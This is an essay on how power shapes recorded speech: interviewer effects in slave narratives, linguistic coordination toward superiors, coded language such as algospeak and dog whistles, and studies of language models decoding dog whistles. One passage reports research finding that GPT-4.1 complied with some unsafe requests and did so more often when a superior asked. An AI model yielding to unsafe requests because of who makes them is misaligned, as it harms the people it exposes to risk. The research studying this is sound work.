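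Interviewers also changed how informants sounded. John Lomax, the project's folklore editor, drew up a standard set of spellings for black speech. In *Race and Place*, Tilton argues that writers who used it replaced regional differences with one supposed black dialect. She measured how often about a hundred dialect spellings occurred in some 2,400 interviews and found that white interviewers used them significantly more than black interviewers did. One of the most common was "wuz" for "was", which shows almost nothing about pronunciation, since most Americans say the word that way. In a related set of interviews, mostly with white southerners, the project's writers used dialect spelling more for black informants than for white ones.

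Alsberg tried to limit the use of dialect spelling. In a memorandum that Early quotes, he asked interviewers to put "truth to idiom" first and exact pronunciation second, and he listed 21 spellings to avoid. The advice had little effect. The racial pattern also had exceptions, such as Ladson's interview with Hamlin, which is full of dialect spelling. Readers can't treat these spellings as a recording of anyone's voice, and neither can people who use the text to train computer programs on how people speak.

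### Counting words

Kambhampati tried to measure the interviewer's effect without classifying each interview by hand. Of his 1,463 interviews, black interviewers conducted 46 of the 50 in Florida but only 5 of the 244 in South Carolina, so an apparent effect of the interviewer might reflect differences between states. He therefore repeated his tests on Arkansas alone, where black interviewers conducted 161 interviews and white interviewers 574. Many former slaves in Arkansas had lived elsewhere in the South before emancipation, so as a group they were roughly representative of the whole region.

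He first counted words and described the results as adjusted for the length of each interview. But multiplying the averages in his tables by the number of interviews gives whole numbers of mentions, so they must be raw counts. The black interviewers' texts were longer, averaging 1,020 words against 741, and the last column below corrects for this difference.

| Words counted | Mentions per interview, white interviewers | Mentions per interview, black interviewers | Black-to-white ratio, per interview | Black-to-white ratio, per word |
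|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whips, whipped, whipping | 0.41 | 1.15 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Beat, hurt | 0.49 | 0.80 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Patrollers (slave patrols) | 0.19 | 0.33 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Bred, breed, breeding | 0.04 | 0.12 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| KKK, Klux, Klan | 0.37 | 0.72 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Happy | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Correcting for length shrinks most of the differences without reversing them, but it widens the difference for "happy", which was about twice as frequent per word in interviews by white people. The extra length may itself be a sign of candour, though Kambhampati acknowledged that white interviewers may just have written down less of what they heard.

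His figures for whipping need more caution than the others. In Arkansas he reported 2.46 mentions per interview for black interviewers and 0.29 for white ones. The first figure implies 396 mentions in 161 interviews, but his figure for all 286 interviews by black people, which include those 161, implies only 330. At least one figure must be wrong, unless he counted differently each time. He probably also missed some of the whippings that people described to white interviewers, who often wrote "whup" or "whoop" for "whip", as Bolton's did. Kambhampati corrected common misspellings by hand, but "whoop" is also an ordinary English word, and it still appears in his later results among words more typical of white interviewers' texts.

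### Topics and sentiment

Kambhampati next used a topic model, a statistical method that sorts words that tend to occur together into groups, or topics, and estimates how much of each document belongs to each topic. The researcher interprets each topic from its most typical words. With ten topics, one topic in the Arkansas interviews featured "whip", "patroller", "run" and "master". It accounted for 19.3 per cent of the average interview by a black interviewer and 11.9 per cent of the average interview by a white one. In the full collection, a similar topic that included "overseer" and "whip" accounted for 14.2 and 7.5 per cent respectively.

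Another Arkansas topic, with words such as "vote" and "farm", seemed to concern life after slavery. It made up 18.9 per cent of the average interview by a white interviewer and 3.6 per cent of the average interview by a black one. Kambhampati suggested that people avoided white interviewers' questions about slavery by talking about later years. The interviewers may also have asked about different things. Lomax's questionnaire favoured daily life and folklore. The poet Sterling Brown, the project's editor for black affairs, later added questions about voting, rebellion and the Ku Klux Klan, but some interviewers never used them.

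To check that the overall difference was larger than ordinary variation, Kambhampati split one group's interviews into halves and measured how far apart the halves were in their average mixtures of topics. White and black interviewers' texts were further apart than the halves, whether he used two topics or a hundred. He then had a program guess each interviewer's race from the mixture of topics alone. It was right 92 per cent of the time in Arkansas and 86 per cent in the full collection, but always guessing "white" would have been right 78 and 80 per cent of the time.

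The program may also have picked up differences in how the interviewers wrote more than differences in what the former slaves said. In the full collection, five topics were more prominent in white interviewers' texts, and four of those consisted largely of dialect spellings. The program could tell the two sets of interviews apart partly because white interviewers spelled "there" as "dere". The topics about whipping are better evidence of what people said, though they also depend on how the interviewer spelled the word.

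His last method failed, as he acknowledged. He took every sentence containing the word "master" and added up its word scores from a dictionary that rates words as positive or negative. In Arkansas the average was 0.086 for white interviewers and 0.060 for black ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36), and the gap was even smaller in the full collection. The dictionary rated "master" as strongly positive, so he had to remove it. "Have" lowered the scores more than any other word, and "not happy" counted as positive. Language models now handle negation and unusual spelling much better than word lists, so a researcher could repeat the test with one and compare its ratings with Escott's.

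Kambhampati's results point in the same direction as Escott's, and the Arkansas check makes it less likely that differences between states explain them. But they add less certainty than he claimed, because spelling affects a word count more than it affects a person reading for meaning.

### John B. Cade's interviewers

John B. Cade, a black historian at Southern University in Louisiana, began collecting former slaves' testimony in 1929, several years before the Federal Writers' Project. He wanted to refute the white historian Ulrich B. Phillips, who had written in 1918 that most slaves did not much mind slavery. Cade's interviewers were black students, many of them descended from slaves, and they called the people they visited Mister, Miss, Uncle or Aunt. Their first 82 interviews later burned, but Cade had summarised them in an article, "Out of the Mouths of Ex-Slaves" (1935). From 1935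 to 1938 he organised more than 200 others, which the university's library kept and archivists put online in the 2010s.

The testimony is harsher than most of what white interviewers recorded. Early quotes Sarah Thomas of Texas, whose owner whipped her so badly that others had to carry her to her cabin and she took two months to recover. Luncendy Hall said her owner had raped her and fathered her daughter, and that she had despised him ever since. Mark Slater recited a prayer in which he had often heard slaves ask God to "control Ole Master's temper so he will not be so mean to us". Few sources preserve the slaves' private talk so directly, although no one wrote it down for seventy years.

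Cade's project also had a purpose that his informants could probably guess. Interviewers asked about punishments and ended by asking whether the person had enjoyed slavery. Everyone in the 1929 group said they preferred freedom, as did most of the later group. This answer is to be expected, so it shows little about how strongly each person felt. The accounts of particular injuries are more informative. Because Cade's project differed from the government's in its questions and aims as well as its interviewers' race, comparing the two can't isolate the effect of race.

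At least one man, Martin Jackson, gave interviews to both Cade's students and the government. A. B. Young, one of the students, interviewed him in 1935 and wrote a plain summary of what he said about punishments, clothing, amusements and religion. Two years later a white interviewer for the government portrayed him as a near-legendary figure who had served in both the Civil War and the First World War. Yet the same interviewer recorded Jackson's remark that many old slaves "closes the door before they tell the truth", so Jackson was evidently willing to tell a white visitor that others were holding back.

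### Interviewers in present-day surveys

Survey researchers have found similar effects among people who were never slaves. In "Who's Asking?" (2016), the political scientists Claire Adida, Karen Ferree, Daniel Posner and Amanda Lea Robinson found that survey respondents in 14 African countries gave systematically different answers to interviewers from their own ethnic group than to interviewers from other groups. The size of the difference depended on the question, as it did for former slaves, and it was largest where the interviewer's and respondent's groups had a history of political competition and conflict.

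That last finding suggests that respondents react to what the interviewer's group might do to them or think of them, and not only to an outsider's presence. It also means that a national average can hide a large effect between two particular groups. Analysts can look for such effects only if the survey organisation records who conducted each interview. Kambhampati had to leave out hundreds of former slaves' interviews because nobody had noted the interviewer's name or historians could no longer establish the interviewer's race.

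## Measuring deference in recorded conversations

Escott could compare former slaves' answers because he knew who had asked the questions. In court transcripts, company emails and online discussions, researchers often know the rank of each participant. Some have used these records to measure how people's wording changes when they address someone more powerful, including their use of small words such as "the" and "of".

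### The weight of a request

Brown and Levinson (1978), in *Universals in language usage*, tried to explain why speakers of three unrelated languages build polite sentences in such similar ways. In their theory, a request threatens the hearer's face, meaning his wish to be respected and left alone, and the speaker softens it more when the threat is more serious. They wrote the seriousness as a sum:

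W = D + P + R

W is the weight of the request, D the social distance between the two people, P the hearer's power over the speaker and R the size of the imposition.

Suppose a tenant wants to borrow a ladder, a small imposition scored as 2. If he asks a neighbour he knows well, who is at distance 1 and has no power over him, the total, W, is 3, and "Lend us your ladder" will do. His landlord is at distance 3 and has power 4 over him, so W is 9, and the tenant may begin by apologising for the trouble. If the landlord wants to borrow the tenant's ladder, the distance is the same but power drops to 0, so W is 5 and the landlord can be brisker.

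Nobody has a unit for distance or power, so these numbers are only illustrative. But they show why it is hard to infer the cause of polite wording. If the tenant asks a complete stranger of his own rank (D = 5) for the loan of a horse (R = 4), the request also weighs 9. A very polite letter may come from someone who fears the reader, doesn't know him or is asking a great deal of him. The formula has no term for what the writer thinks of the reader.

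### Why speakers move towards each other

The social psychologist Howard Giles and his colleagues developed accommodation theory, which concerns how people adjust their speech to the person they are talking to. *Coordinating Chaos* (Litterer, Jurgens and Card, 2025), a review of research on such adjustment, explains that people are thought to do it mainly to win approval, though they may also be following a cultural norm or pursuing a practical aim. Sometimes they move away from the other person's style instead, especially when they feel their group's identity is under threat.

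People with little power usually need approval more, so one would expect them to adjust their speech more to match the person they are talking to. Researchers in an early study found that the American talk-show host Larry King matched the vocal pitch of high-status guests, such as President Clinton, more closely than that of low-status ones. The opposite pattern is also possible, because powerful people may adapt their speech to be understood. Too much adjustment can also fail to please, because near-complete imitation can seem cloying or derisive (Doyle, Yurovsky and Frank, 2016, *A robust framework for estimating linguistic alignment in Twitter conversations*).

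### Counting echoes

In *Echoes of Power* (2011), Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Lee and colleagues looked for accommodation in function words, which hold a sentence together but carry little meaning of their own. They used 451 of these words in eight categories, including articles, prepositions, conjunctions and personal pronouns. People need such words whatever the subject and choose them mostly without thinking, so the same measure can work in a courtroom and on a website.

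For each category, the researchers calculated

C = P(the reply uses the category, given that the previous remark did) − P(the reply uses the category)

The second term is the replier's base rate in that conversation. Subtracting it prevents someone who uses many articles ("a", "an" and "the") regardless of what the other person says from looking accommodating. In the invented example below, a judge and a lawyer each reply to 100 of the other's remarks, and the category is articles.

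| | Lawyer's replies with an article | Judge's replies with an article |
|---|---|---|
| After a remark with an article | 48 of 60 (80%) | 39 of 60 (65%) |
| After a remark without one | 22 of 40 (55%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| All replies | 70 of 100 (70%) | 63 of 100 (63%) |
| Coordination, C | 10 points | 2 points |

The lawyer echoes the judge more than the reverse. To compare groups, the researchers averaged scores over speakers so that a few talkative people would not dominate the result.

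### Lawyers and justices

In the United States Supreme Court, lawyers have thirty minutes to argue each side of a case, and the justices interrupt them with questions. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues analysed 50,389 exchanges from 204 cases, involving 11 justices and 311 lawyers. The lawyers coordinated significantly more with the justices than the justices did with them, and more with the Chief Justice than with the other justices.

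The researchers then divided the justices by how they eventually voted. Lawyers coordinated more with justices who would vote against them than with justices who would vote for them, probably because lawyers depend most on the people they still have to persuade, and they often know beforehand which way a justice leans. The unfavourable justices coordinated less with the lawyers than the favourable ones did.

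Female lawyers coordinated more with the justices than male lawyers did, and the justices coordinated more with male lawyers than with female ones. This could be because women had less power in the courtroom, but it might also reflect general differences in how men and women converse. The researchers could not separate the two explanations.

### Editors who became administrators

Wikipedia's volunteer editors discuss their changes on public talk pages. After a public debate, the community elects some of them as administrators, who can delete pages and block other editors. In 240,436 exchanges from these pages, editors coordinated more with administrators than with other editors, as the theory predicts. But administrators also coordinated more with others than ordinary editors did, the reverse of what the researchers had expected.

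The explanation came from the administrators' earlier messages. Before they had any special status, future administrators already coordinated more than other editors. During the elections, they also coordinated more than the candidates who lost. Perhaps the community tends to elect people who adapt to others.

After their election, new administrators coordinated less than they had before, and others coordinated more with them. The change was sharpest in the second month. Candidates who lost began to coordinate more. Comparing people with themselves removes stable differences of personality, so it gives better evidence of an effect of status than comparing administrators with everyone else. However, promotion also changes what a person does. New administrators wrote more messages, presumably about different things, such as disputes and deletions.

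### Strong local cues and weak general ones

The researchers also tested whether a program could tell which of two people had the higher status. Guessing would be right half the time. When trained and tested on Supreme Court conversations, a program that used only coordination was right 70.4 per cent of the time, while one that used the frequency of every word was right 99.5 per cent of the time, because lawyers say things like "Your Honor". On Wikipedia, the program using coordination was right 57.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 70 per cent for two people who knew the site well.

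When the researchers trained a program on one setting and tested it on the other, coordination predicted rank slightly better than chance, at 55 to 57 per cent, and word frequencies did worse than chance. The obvious signs of deference in word choice are therefore specific to one institution. Coordination carries over between the two, but too weakly to show reliably which speaker in a particular pair ranks higher.

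Computer scientists met the same problem in the emails of Enron, an American energy company that went bankrupt in 2001. One cue to rank they found there was the word "termination", which Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues thought unlikely to work elsewhere. The amount people say or write is no more reliable, since lawyers talk more than justices but Wikipedia's administrators write more after they gain status. Enron's employees also wrote on company accounts, so a manager might read even an email between equals.

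Pronouns may be a more general cue. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026) cites a 2014 study in which Ewa Kacewicz and colleagues gave joint tasks to groups of two to four people and found that leaders said "we" more and "I" less than the others. But an employee who often writes "I" may simply be reporting on his own work. A manager's "we" does not show that her staff agree with her, though a reader collecting statements of what "we" believe could easily mistake it for their opinion.

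### How accommodation can appear where there is none

The subtraction in the coordination measure does not fully remove the effect of base rates. Doyle and colleagues showed that the score can be rewritten as

C = (1 − P(the previous remark uses the category)) × (rate in replies after it does − rate in replies after it does not)

For the lawyer in the example, this gives 0.4 × (80 − 55) = 10 points. If the judge had used an article in 90 of his remarks instead of 60, and the lawyer had responded exactly as before, the lawyer's score would have been 0.1 × 25 = 2.5 points. Two groups with different habits of speech can therefore seem to receive different amounts of deference.

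Doyle and colleagues proposed measuring the change in odds instead. In the example, the odds that the lawyer uses an article are 4 to 1 after a remark with an article and 11 to 9 after one without. The first odds are about 3.3 times the second, and this ratio does not depend on how often the judge uses articles. Odds also account for the fact that a very common word has little room to become more common. Quadrupling the odds raises a rate of 50 per cent to 80, but a rate of 80 per cent only to 94.

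Their model also handles conversations that are too short to give a reliable score. It estimates accommodation for each pair of speakers partly from the other pairs, assuming that pairs are similar unless the data strongly suggest otherwise. In simulations where the researchers had set the true amount of accommodation, the new estimates followed it consistently for both rare and common words, while the older measure did not. They then applied both measures to Twitter, where an earlier study had found no significant effect of power. They again found almost no effect with the older measure, but detected one with their model.

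Length is a more serious problem for the Supreme Court results. Long remarks tend to get long replies, and they are more likely to contain an article or any other kind of word. Suppose a judge asks 50 long questions and 50 short ones, and the lawyer answers each at similar length. Both use an article in 90 per cent of their long remarks and 50 per cent of their short ones. The lawyer uses an article in 70 per cent of his replies overall, but in about 76 per cent of those that follow a question with an article, because more of those questions were long. That difference gives him a score of nearly 6 points, even though he took no notice of the judge's wording.

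Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Understanding Confounding Effects in Linguistic Coordination*, re-examined the Supreme Court and Wikipedia data. They measured how much a remark's use of a word category helped to predict its use in the reply, then repeated the measurement among replies of similar length. For lawyers replying to justices, the scores for impersonal pronouns, auxiliary verbs and articles fell to between a fifth and a seventh of their original size. For justices replying to lawyers, the scores for five of the eight categories fell almost to zero. Nearly all of the difference between lawyers and justices could be due to length.

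Some coordination remained, and Gao and colleagues checked whether it came only from the topic, since two people discussing a statute will both use the words that statutes require. They shuffled each speaker's replies within a conversation, which keeps the topic but breaks the link between a remark and its answer. In the Supreme Court data, the remaining coordination disappeared after shuffling, so the topic alone could not have produced it. The Wikipedia result was inconclusive.

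Gao and colleagues found that the difference in word choice was far weaker once they allowed for length, so Litterer and colleagues overstate this result when they write that such replications reversed the earlier findings about power. Gao and colleagues did not test what happened when editors became administrators. Their results also suggest that lawyers matched the length of the justices' remarks more than the justices matched theirs, and a long answer to a long question may itself be a form of deference. Power may still have affected these conversations, but more through the length of replies than through the choice of small words.

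The review compares 25 measures of coordination. It recommends the model by Doyle and colleagues for its handling of word frequency, and a regression by Xu and colleagues (2018) that controls for length. Litterer and colleagues add that both still need thorough testing, and that even the Doyle model has shown some bias in simulations.

### Respect from the more powerful side

Police officers have considerable power over the drivers they stop, so under Brown and Levinson's formula they have little need to be polite to any of them. *Language from police body camera footage shows racial disparities in officer respect* (Voigt, Camp and colleagues, 2017) examined whether officers in Oakland, California, were equally respectful to everyone. According to Colorlines, the study used 183 hours of footage from April 2014, which covered 981 stops by 245 officers and contained 36,738 remarks by the officers.

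The researchers asked people to rate how respectful a sample of these remarks was, then used the ratings to develop a program that could score all the remarks. Officers spoke significantly less respectfully to black people than to white people. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for the officer's race, the seriousness of the offence, and the location and outcome of the stop.

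Courtesy from a superior is more informative than courtesy from a subordinate, because a superior risks little by omitting it. A driver who calls an officer "sir" may be hoping to avoid a fine, but an officer who says "sir" to one driver and not to another is probably treating them differently for reasons of his own. Even so, the footage records the officers' public transcript. The officers wore the cameras, so they had some reason to watch what they said, and the recordings can't show how they talked about drivers among themselves.

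### Deference without approval

Lawyers in the Supreme Court coordinated their language most with the justices who were least likely to agree with them. A reader who took this accommodation as a sign of shared views would get the relationships backwards. Length may explain part of this result too, but the reader would still be wrong.

Openly deferential phrases raise the same difficulty because, as Scott argued, people may use them for protection or reward. "Your humble servant" is better evidence of the reader's higher rank, or of convention, than of the writer's approval.

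Deference is harder to measure when a corpus leaves out the ranks of writer and reader. Suppose that people in two districts have the same opinions and habits, and use a respectful formula in 90 per cent of letters to superiors and 20 per cent of letters to equals. In the first district, 80 per cent of the surviving letters are to superiors, so the formula appears in 76 per cent of all letters. In the second, 30 per cent are to superiors, so it appears in 41 per cent. A researcher who doesn't know the ranks will think that people in the first district respect their superiors much more. If the corpus records them, she can see that people in both districts use the formula at the same rates.

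We can't tell what a tenant thinks of his landlord from their ranks alone. A change in the relationship can help, as it did with Wikipedia's administrators. If a tenant buys his farm and keeps praising his former landlord, the praise is better evidence of his opinion than what he wrote while he could lose the lease. If he stops, he may have been flattering the landlord, or he may have less reason to write to him.

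### Language models in high and low positions

Vijjini and colleagues tested whether language models reproduce the effects of status. They had six models play 14 pairs of roles, such as principal and teacher or justice and lawyer, in conversations of up to 15 turns. In four of the models, the higher-status character used "we" more and "I" less, as the human leaders had. The difference was largest for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. When it played the superior rather than the subordinate, first-person singular pronouns fell from 2.3 to 1.7 per cent of its words and first-person plural pronouns rose from 2.9 to 3.7 per cent.

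The models did not reproduce the difference in coordination. Subordinate characters scored slightly higher in most cases, but not significantly. The researchers counted a speaker as coordinating if its word use was more typical of the other role than of its own, so the result isn't directly comparable with the Supreme Court result.

Status also affected whether a character gave way. Characters played by Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, were persuaded in 25 per cent of conversations with a subordinate and 31 per cent with a superior. GPT-4.1 complied with 6 per cent of unsafe requests from a subordinate and 10 per cent from a superior. Prompting could reduce such differences. When the researchers told GPT-5 to show no bias towards authority, persuasion succeeded in less than 2 per cent of cases for either rank, compared with 16 and 18 per cent before. However, the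 model was then almost never persuaded by anyone, which is different from judging an argument without regard to who makes it.

*Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) analysed WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and found that users and models both accommodated each other. Users did so less than the models, at rates broadly similar to those between people. The less powerful party would be expected to accommodate more, but the models' greater accommodation could also come from training them to be helpful.

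Vijjini and colleagues told each model which position it held, so their results do not show whether a model can recognise rank from wording alone. To test that, researchers could remove names and forms of address from recorded conversations and ask a model which speaker had more power and, separately, whether the other speaker agreed with that person. They should use unpublished conversations, because a model may have been trained on the Supreme Court's transcripts. A careful model could often identify the more powerful speaker, but it would more often say that it could not tell whether the other speaker agreed.

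## Coded language that insiders understand and outsiders miss

People who defer to a powerful listener usually keep their opinions out of what they say. Others express their opinions in public, but word them so that the powerful miss the meaning or can't easily punish anyone for it. Much of this coded language has reached the written record because people spoke, sang or posted it openly, but readers can learn from it only if they know it is coded.

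### Hiding the speaker or hiding the meaning

In his 1989 essay on everyday resistance, Scott distinguished two main kinds of disguise, with many possibilities in between. In one, the message is clear but the messenger is hidden. During the Captain Swing disturbances of the 1830s, English farm labourers came at night, in disguise and carrying torches, to demand the destruction of threshing machines. The farmers knew what the labourers wanted but not who they were. Rumour gives similar protection because many people repeat it and nobody appears to have started it.

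At other times everyone can see who is speaking, but the message has more than one meaning. Scott's examples include trickster tales, slave spirituals about liberation in the Old Testament, and prints of a serf riding a horse led by his lord. They also include threats of arson. In early eighteenth-century France, arsonists would promise a rich farmer or landowner that a red cock would wake him, or offer to light his pipe. The meaning was obvious, but the euphemism gave the speaker "an avenue of retreat".

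The spirituals relied on secrecy, since a slaveholder might hear only a hymn. The threats relied on deniability. A landowner had to understand a threat for it to frighten him, but he could not easily prove that the speaker had meant fire. A code that relies on deniability can therefore remain useful after outsiders have understood it.

Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in Maryland in 1838, explained one code in his autobiography *My Bondage and My Freedom* (1855). While he and his friends were planning an earlier escape attempt, they sang that they were bound for Canaan, by which they meant the North as well as heaven. In a previous book, he wrote that he was astonished that some northerners took slaves' singing as evidence of contentment.

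Barker (2015), in *Spatial Dialectics*, argues that song gave plantation slaves a space to subvert and resist white rule, and that their religion treated the material and the spiritual as one. If so, reading "heaven" as only a code word for "the North" loses part of what the singers meant. Douglass's account also doesn't show that everyone who sang about Canaan was planning to escape.

### Signifying

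Signifying is a form of indirect speech among black Americans in which the speaker implies a point and the listener works it out from what they both know. The anthropologist Claudia Mitchell-Kernan, who studied it in Oakland, California, in the 1960s, reported an exchange between two sisters. One was pregnant and had told nobody. The other noticed and suggested she start having a slimming drink for lunch. The pregnant woman agreed that she was putting on a little weight. Her sister showed that she knew by replying that they were both standing there soaking wet and the pregnant woman was still trying to say it wasn't raining.

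Neither sister mentioned the pregnancy or used a word with a secret meaning. Someone with only a transcript might think they were discussing diets and the weather.

The literary scholar Henry Louis Gates Jr. took the title of *The Signifying Monkey* (1988) from a group of tales in which a monkey tells a lion that an elephant has been insulting him. The lion attacks the elephant and loses. Gates observed that the lion's mistake is to take the monkey's words literally.

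People signify among equals to tease a friend, criticise a relative or show off their skill, so signifying does not in itself show that the speaker is afraid. But the same skill is useful in front of an employer or a police officer, who may not notice the criticism.

### The grass mud horse and the river crab

In early 2009, Chinese internet users began circulating stories and videos about the grass mud horse, an invented animal that looks like an alpaca and lives in a desert. Its name, *cao ni ma*, sounds like an obscene insult about the listener's mother, although the tones and written characters are different. In one video, a choir of children's voices sings about the grass mud horses defeating the river crabs that had invaded their grassland.

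"River crab" is *hexie* in Chinese, which sounds almost the same as the word for harmony. China's leaders said at the time that they were building a "harmonious society", and when censors deleted a post, internet users joked that it had been "harmonised". The song is therefore about internet users defeating the censors. Someone who looks only at the characters finds a story about animals, though reading them aloud may reveal the insult. Understanding the politics also requires knowing the official slogan and the joke about it.

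Foreign newspapers were explaining the pun within months, but people could still use it to mock censorship without naming it. In 2010, supporters of the artist Ai Weiwei gathered to eat river crabs at his Shanghai studio, which the authorities had ordered him to demolish. By then the authorities almost certainly understood the meaning, but eating crab was not a crime. Not everyone who shared the videos necessarily opposed the government, since many may simply have enjoyed a rude joke.

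### Writing for an algorithm

On social media, software often takes the place of the powerful listener, removing posts or showing them to fewer people. Algospeak is wording that users adopt to avoid this. It includes respellings, emojis and substitute words, such as "unalive" for "kill" or "die". Other users usually understand it easily, because it has to get past the software and still make sense to people.

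Daniel Klug of Carnegie Mellon University and two colleagues interviewed 19 TikTok creators about algospeak in June and July 2022. They recruited them by searching TikTok for videos that used any of 70 known terms and writing to 198 creators. The creators they interviewed tried to anticipate how the moderation software would process a video, and chose wording that would still let the intended audience find it. The study's examples include "lesbian" spelled with a dollar sign. Participants thought the moderation ignored context, seemed random, made mistakes and was biased against marginalised communities.

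In these interviews, some creators who covered legitimate subjects, such as sex education or mental health, explained why they changed their wording. The interviews can't show how many people use algospeak for harmful purposes, because the researchers left out videos that showed extremism, crime or graphic violence. Sixteen of the 19 participants were white. Creators may also be wrong about how an algorithm works.

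In an interview published by the University of Illinois, the anthropologist Kendra Calhoun said that TikTok's moderation disproportionately affects people who are already marginalised. She calls their response "linguistic self-censorship". A creator who writes "unalive" manages to discuss a subject that the platform might have suppressed, but she gives up the word she would have preferred. Calhoun's term draws attention to this concession, which the word "resistance" can obscure.

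Such words can spread well beyond the people who needed them, as the linguist Adam Aleksic describes in his book *Algospeak* (2025). According to Publishers Weekly's review, *Algospeak*, new terms often start in particular online communities and slowly reach other groups. Kirkus Reviews' *ALGOSPEAK* gives his example of "unalive", a euphemism people now use in ordinary conversation.

In Harvard Gazette's *Our viral vocabulary* (2025), Aleksic said that recommendation algorithms speed up the process because creators repeat words they know are going viral. He described language as "almost a form of resistance", but was also concerned about words from incels, men who call themselves involuntary celibates, many of them violently hostile to women. Their suffix "-maxxing", for improving or increasing something, has become so common that people who want to eat more burritos can talk of "burrito-maxxing".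 Someone who says this is probably not an incel and may never have heard of them.

### Dog whistles

A dog whistle is an expression that has an ordinary meaning for most of the public and a further, often offensive, meaning for a smaller group. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "cosmopolitan", which the American senator Josh Hawley used in a 2019 speech criticising a "cosmopolitan elite". According to the paper, many listeners would think of worldly or well-travelled people, while others would recognise an attack on Jews.

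On one account of dog whistles, insiders recognise what kind of person talks this way and infer the hidden meaning from that. Outsiders hear only the literal statement. If a critic objects, the speaker can say he meant nothing more. An innocent speaker would say the same, so the critic can't tell from the words alone what the speaker intended.

Some dog whistles only signal who the speaker is. For example, evangelical Christians hear "wonder-working power" as a sign that the speaker is one of them, and the phrase is not hateful. Others change what the sentence means, as when a phrase that appears to be about a place or a policy refers to a racial group.

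Powerful people also use coded language. A dog whistle lets a senator express part of the hidden transcript of the powerful in public. Mendelsohn and colleagues searched speeches in the United States Congress from 1920 to 2020 for racial dog whistles. The share of speeches containing one began to rise in the civil rights era, as open racism was becoming less acceptable, and kept rising until the 1990s. The search also counted literal uses of the terms, so some of the increase may only reflect more debate on subjects such as welfare. The researchers presented the analysis as a check against established history rather than a new finding.

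Some gay and lesbian creators use coded words online to get past moderators, and so do white supremacists. Coded language therefore does not show that a speaker is subordinate. A reader has to find out who could punish whom, and what the speaker wanted to say about other people.

### Tests of language models

Mendelsohn and colleagues compiled a glossary of 340 dog whistles in English, with more than 1,000 variant forms, and used it to test GPT-3, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT. They tried 480 terms and variants with 12 prompts each. GPT-3 gave the hidden meaning in 8.5 per cent of its answers when the prompt neither defined a dog whistle nor hinted at a secret meaning, and in 54.3 per cent when the prompt did both. Across all prompts, it gave the hidden meaning in 56.0 per cent of answers about dog whistles from formal politics and 29.4 per cent of those about online ones.

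They also tested Perspective API, a Google tool that scores how toxic a text is likely to seem to readers. They inserted racist, antisemitic and transphobic terms into 237 hateful sentence templates. The tool rated the sentences much less toxic when they contained a dog whistle than when they named the same group in ordinary words.

In *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024) tested four later models on 100 sentences, half containing a dog whistle, and compared the models with 62 online workers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the workers and two of the models.

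| Task | Online workers | GPT-4, without examples | Gemini, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a dog whistle is present | 66.8 | 85.0 | 86.7 |
| Identify it | 49.0 | 59.8 | 75.5 |
| Define it | 47.3 | 54.6 | 73.5 |

Both models did better than the workers, but the workers were members of the general public, so the result doesn't show how the models compare with insiders. The models were much better at detecting that something was coded than at explaining it. Sometimes they picked out a provocative phrase that was not the dog whistle.

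GPT-4 did better when the researchers told it a word's hidden meaning and asked which sentences used the word that way. When they kept only the answers it repeated every time, up to 96.2 per cent of the uses it marked as coded were correct. They then had GPT-4 sort 100,000 passages from Reddit and Congress, which produced 16,550 coded examples of 298 dog whistles. They checked 400 of these by hand, and 85.3 per cent fitted the glossary's definitions.

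de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025), in *IYKYK*, turned to the private vocabulary of two extremist forums, the white supremacist Stormfront and the misogynist Incels. They collected 19.4 million posts, and doctoral researchers who specialised in these groups judged the models' answers. When Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, received only a term and a general description of in-group language, it correctly defined 44.7 per cent of the terms from Incels. With fuller instructions and ten posts that used the term, it defined 90.3 per cent. For Stormfront, the figure with ten posts was 73.5 per cent, perhaps because that forum relies more on acronyms and symbols, which are hard to work out from context.

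These results are for models from 2024 or earlier. Models have improved greatly since then and may well recognise more of the same terms without help, but we can't tell how many from the old scores. The results also don't show how well a model can detect a code that nobody has yet explained. *Making FETCH! Happen* (2024) found only two earlier studies on detecting dog whistles in English, and both had tested models on new dog whistles only on a small scale.

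### What a model can get wrong

A model that can't decode coded language may interpret it literally or guess a plausible meaning. In one post from the incel forum, Llama 3.3 interpreted the slang for suicide as forming romantic relationships. The same kind of mistake would hide a subordinate group's views. If a model interpreted Douglass's song only as a wish for heaven, its output would include the religious feeling but omit the wish to leave the plantation.

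A model may instead learn the code late, from outsiders' explanations of it. Mendelsohn and colleagues suggested that GPT-3 might have learned dog whistles from extremist writing or merely memorised articles that exposed them, but their results can't distinguish the two. Their own glossary came from academic work, news reports, blogs and public wikis, and they acknowledged that they were outsiders to nearly all the groups in it. Insiders had little reason to help, since a code is less useful to them once it has been explained. The test could therefore cover only codes that outsiders had already discovered.

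Outsiders can also explain a coded word correctly but mislead readers about the people who use it. An article written for moderators may describe algospeak as a way around the rules without mentioning that some people use it to discuss their own sexuality or a friend's suicide. A model that learned about algospeak only from such articles might assume that everyone who uses it has something to hide.

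A model may detect a term's hidden meaning but misidentify who is using it and why. In 2001 the congresswoman Cynthia McKinney warned of fears in the Muslim world that the United States would turn its campaign against terrorism into a war against Islam. GPT-4 classified her use of "terrorist" as a dog whistle, but Kruk and colleagues judged that she was drawing attention to the word's anti-Muslim meaning in order to object to it. Most of the errors that remained after they checked the results by hand and allowed for new coded meanings were of this kind.

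Some coded words were first used by the groups they now target. The glossary includes "goy", a Yiddish word for a non-Jewish person that antisemites have taken up, and "baby mama", which comes from African American English. If a model associates these words only with their hostile users, it will misclassify the original groups' writing as hostile, and a filter that relies on the model could remove it.

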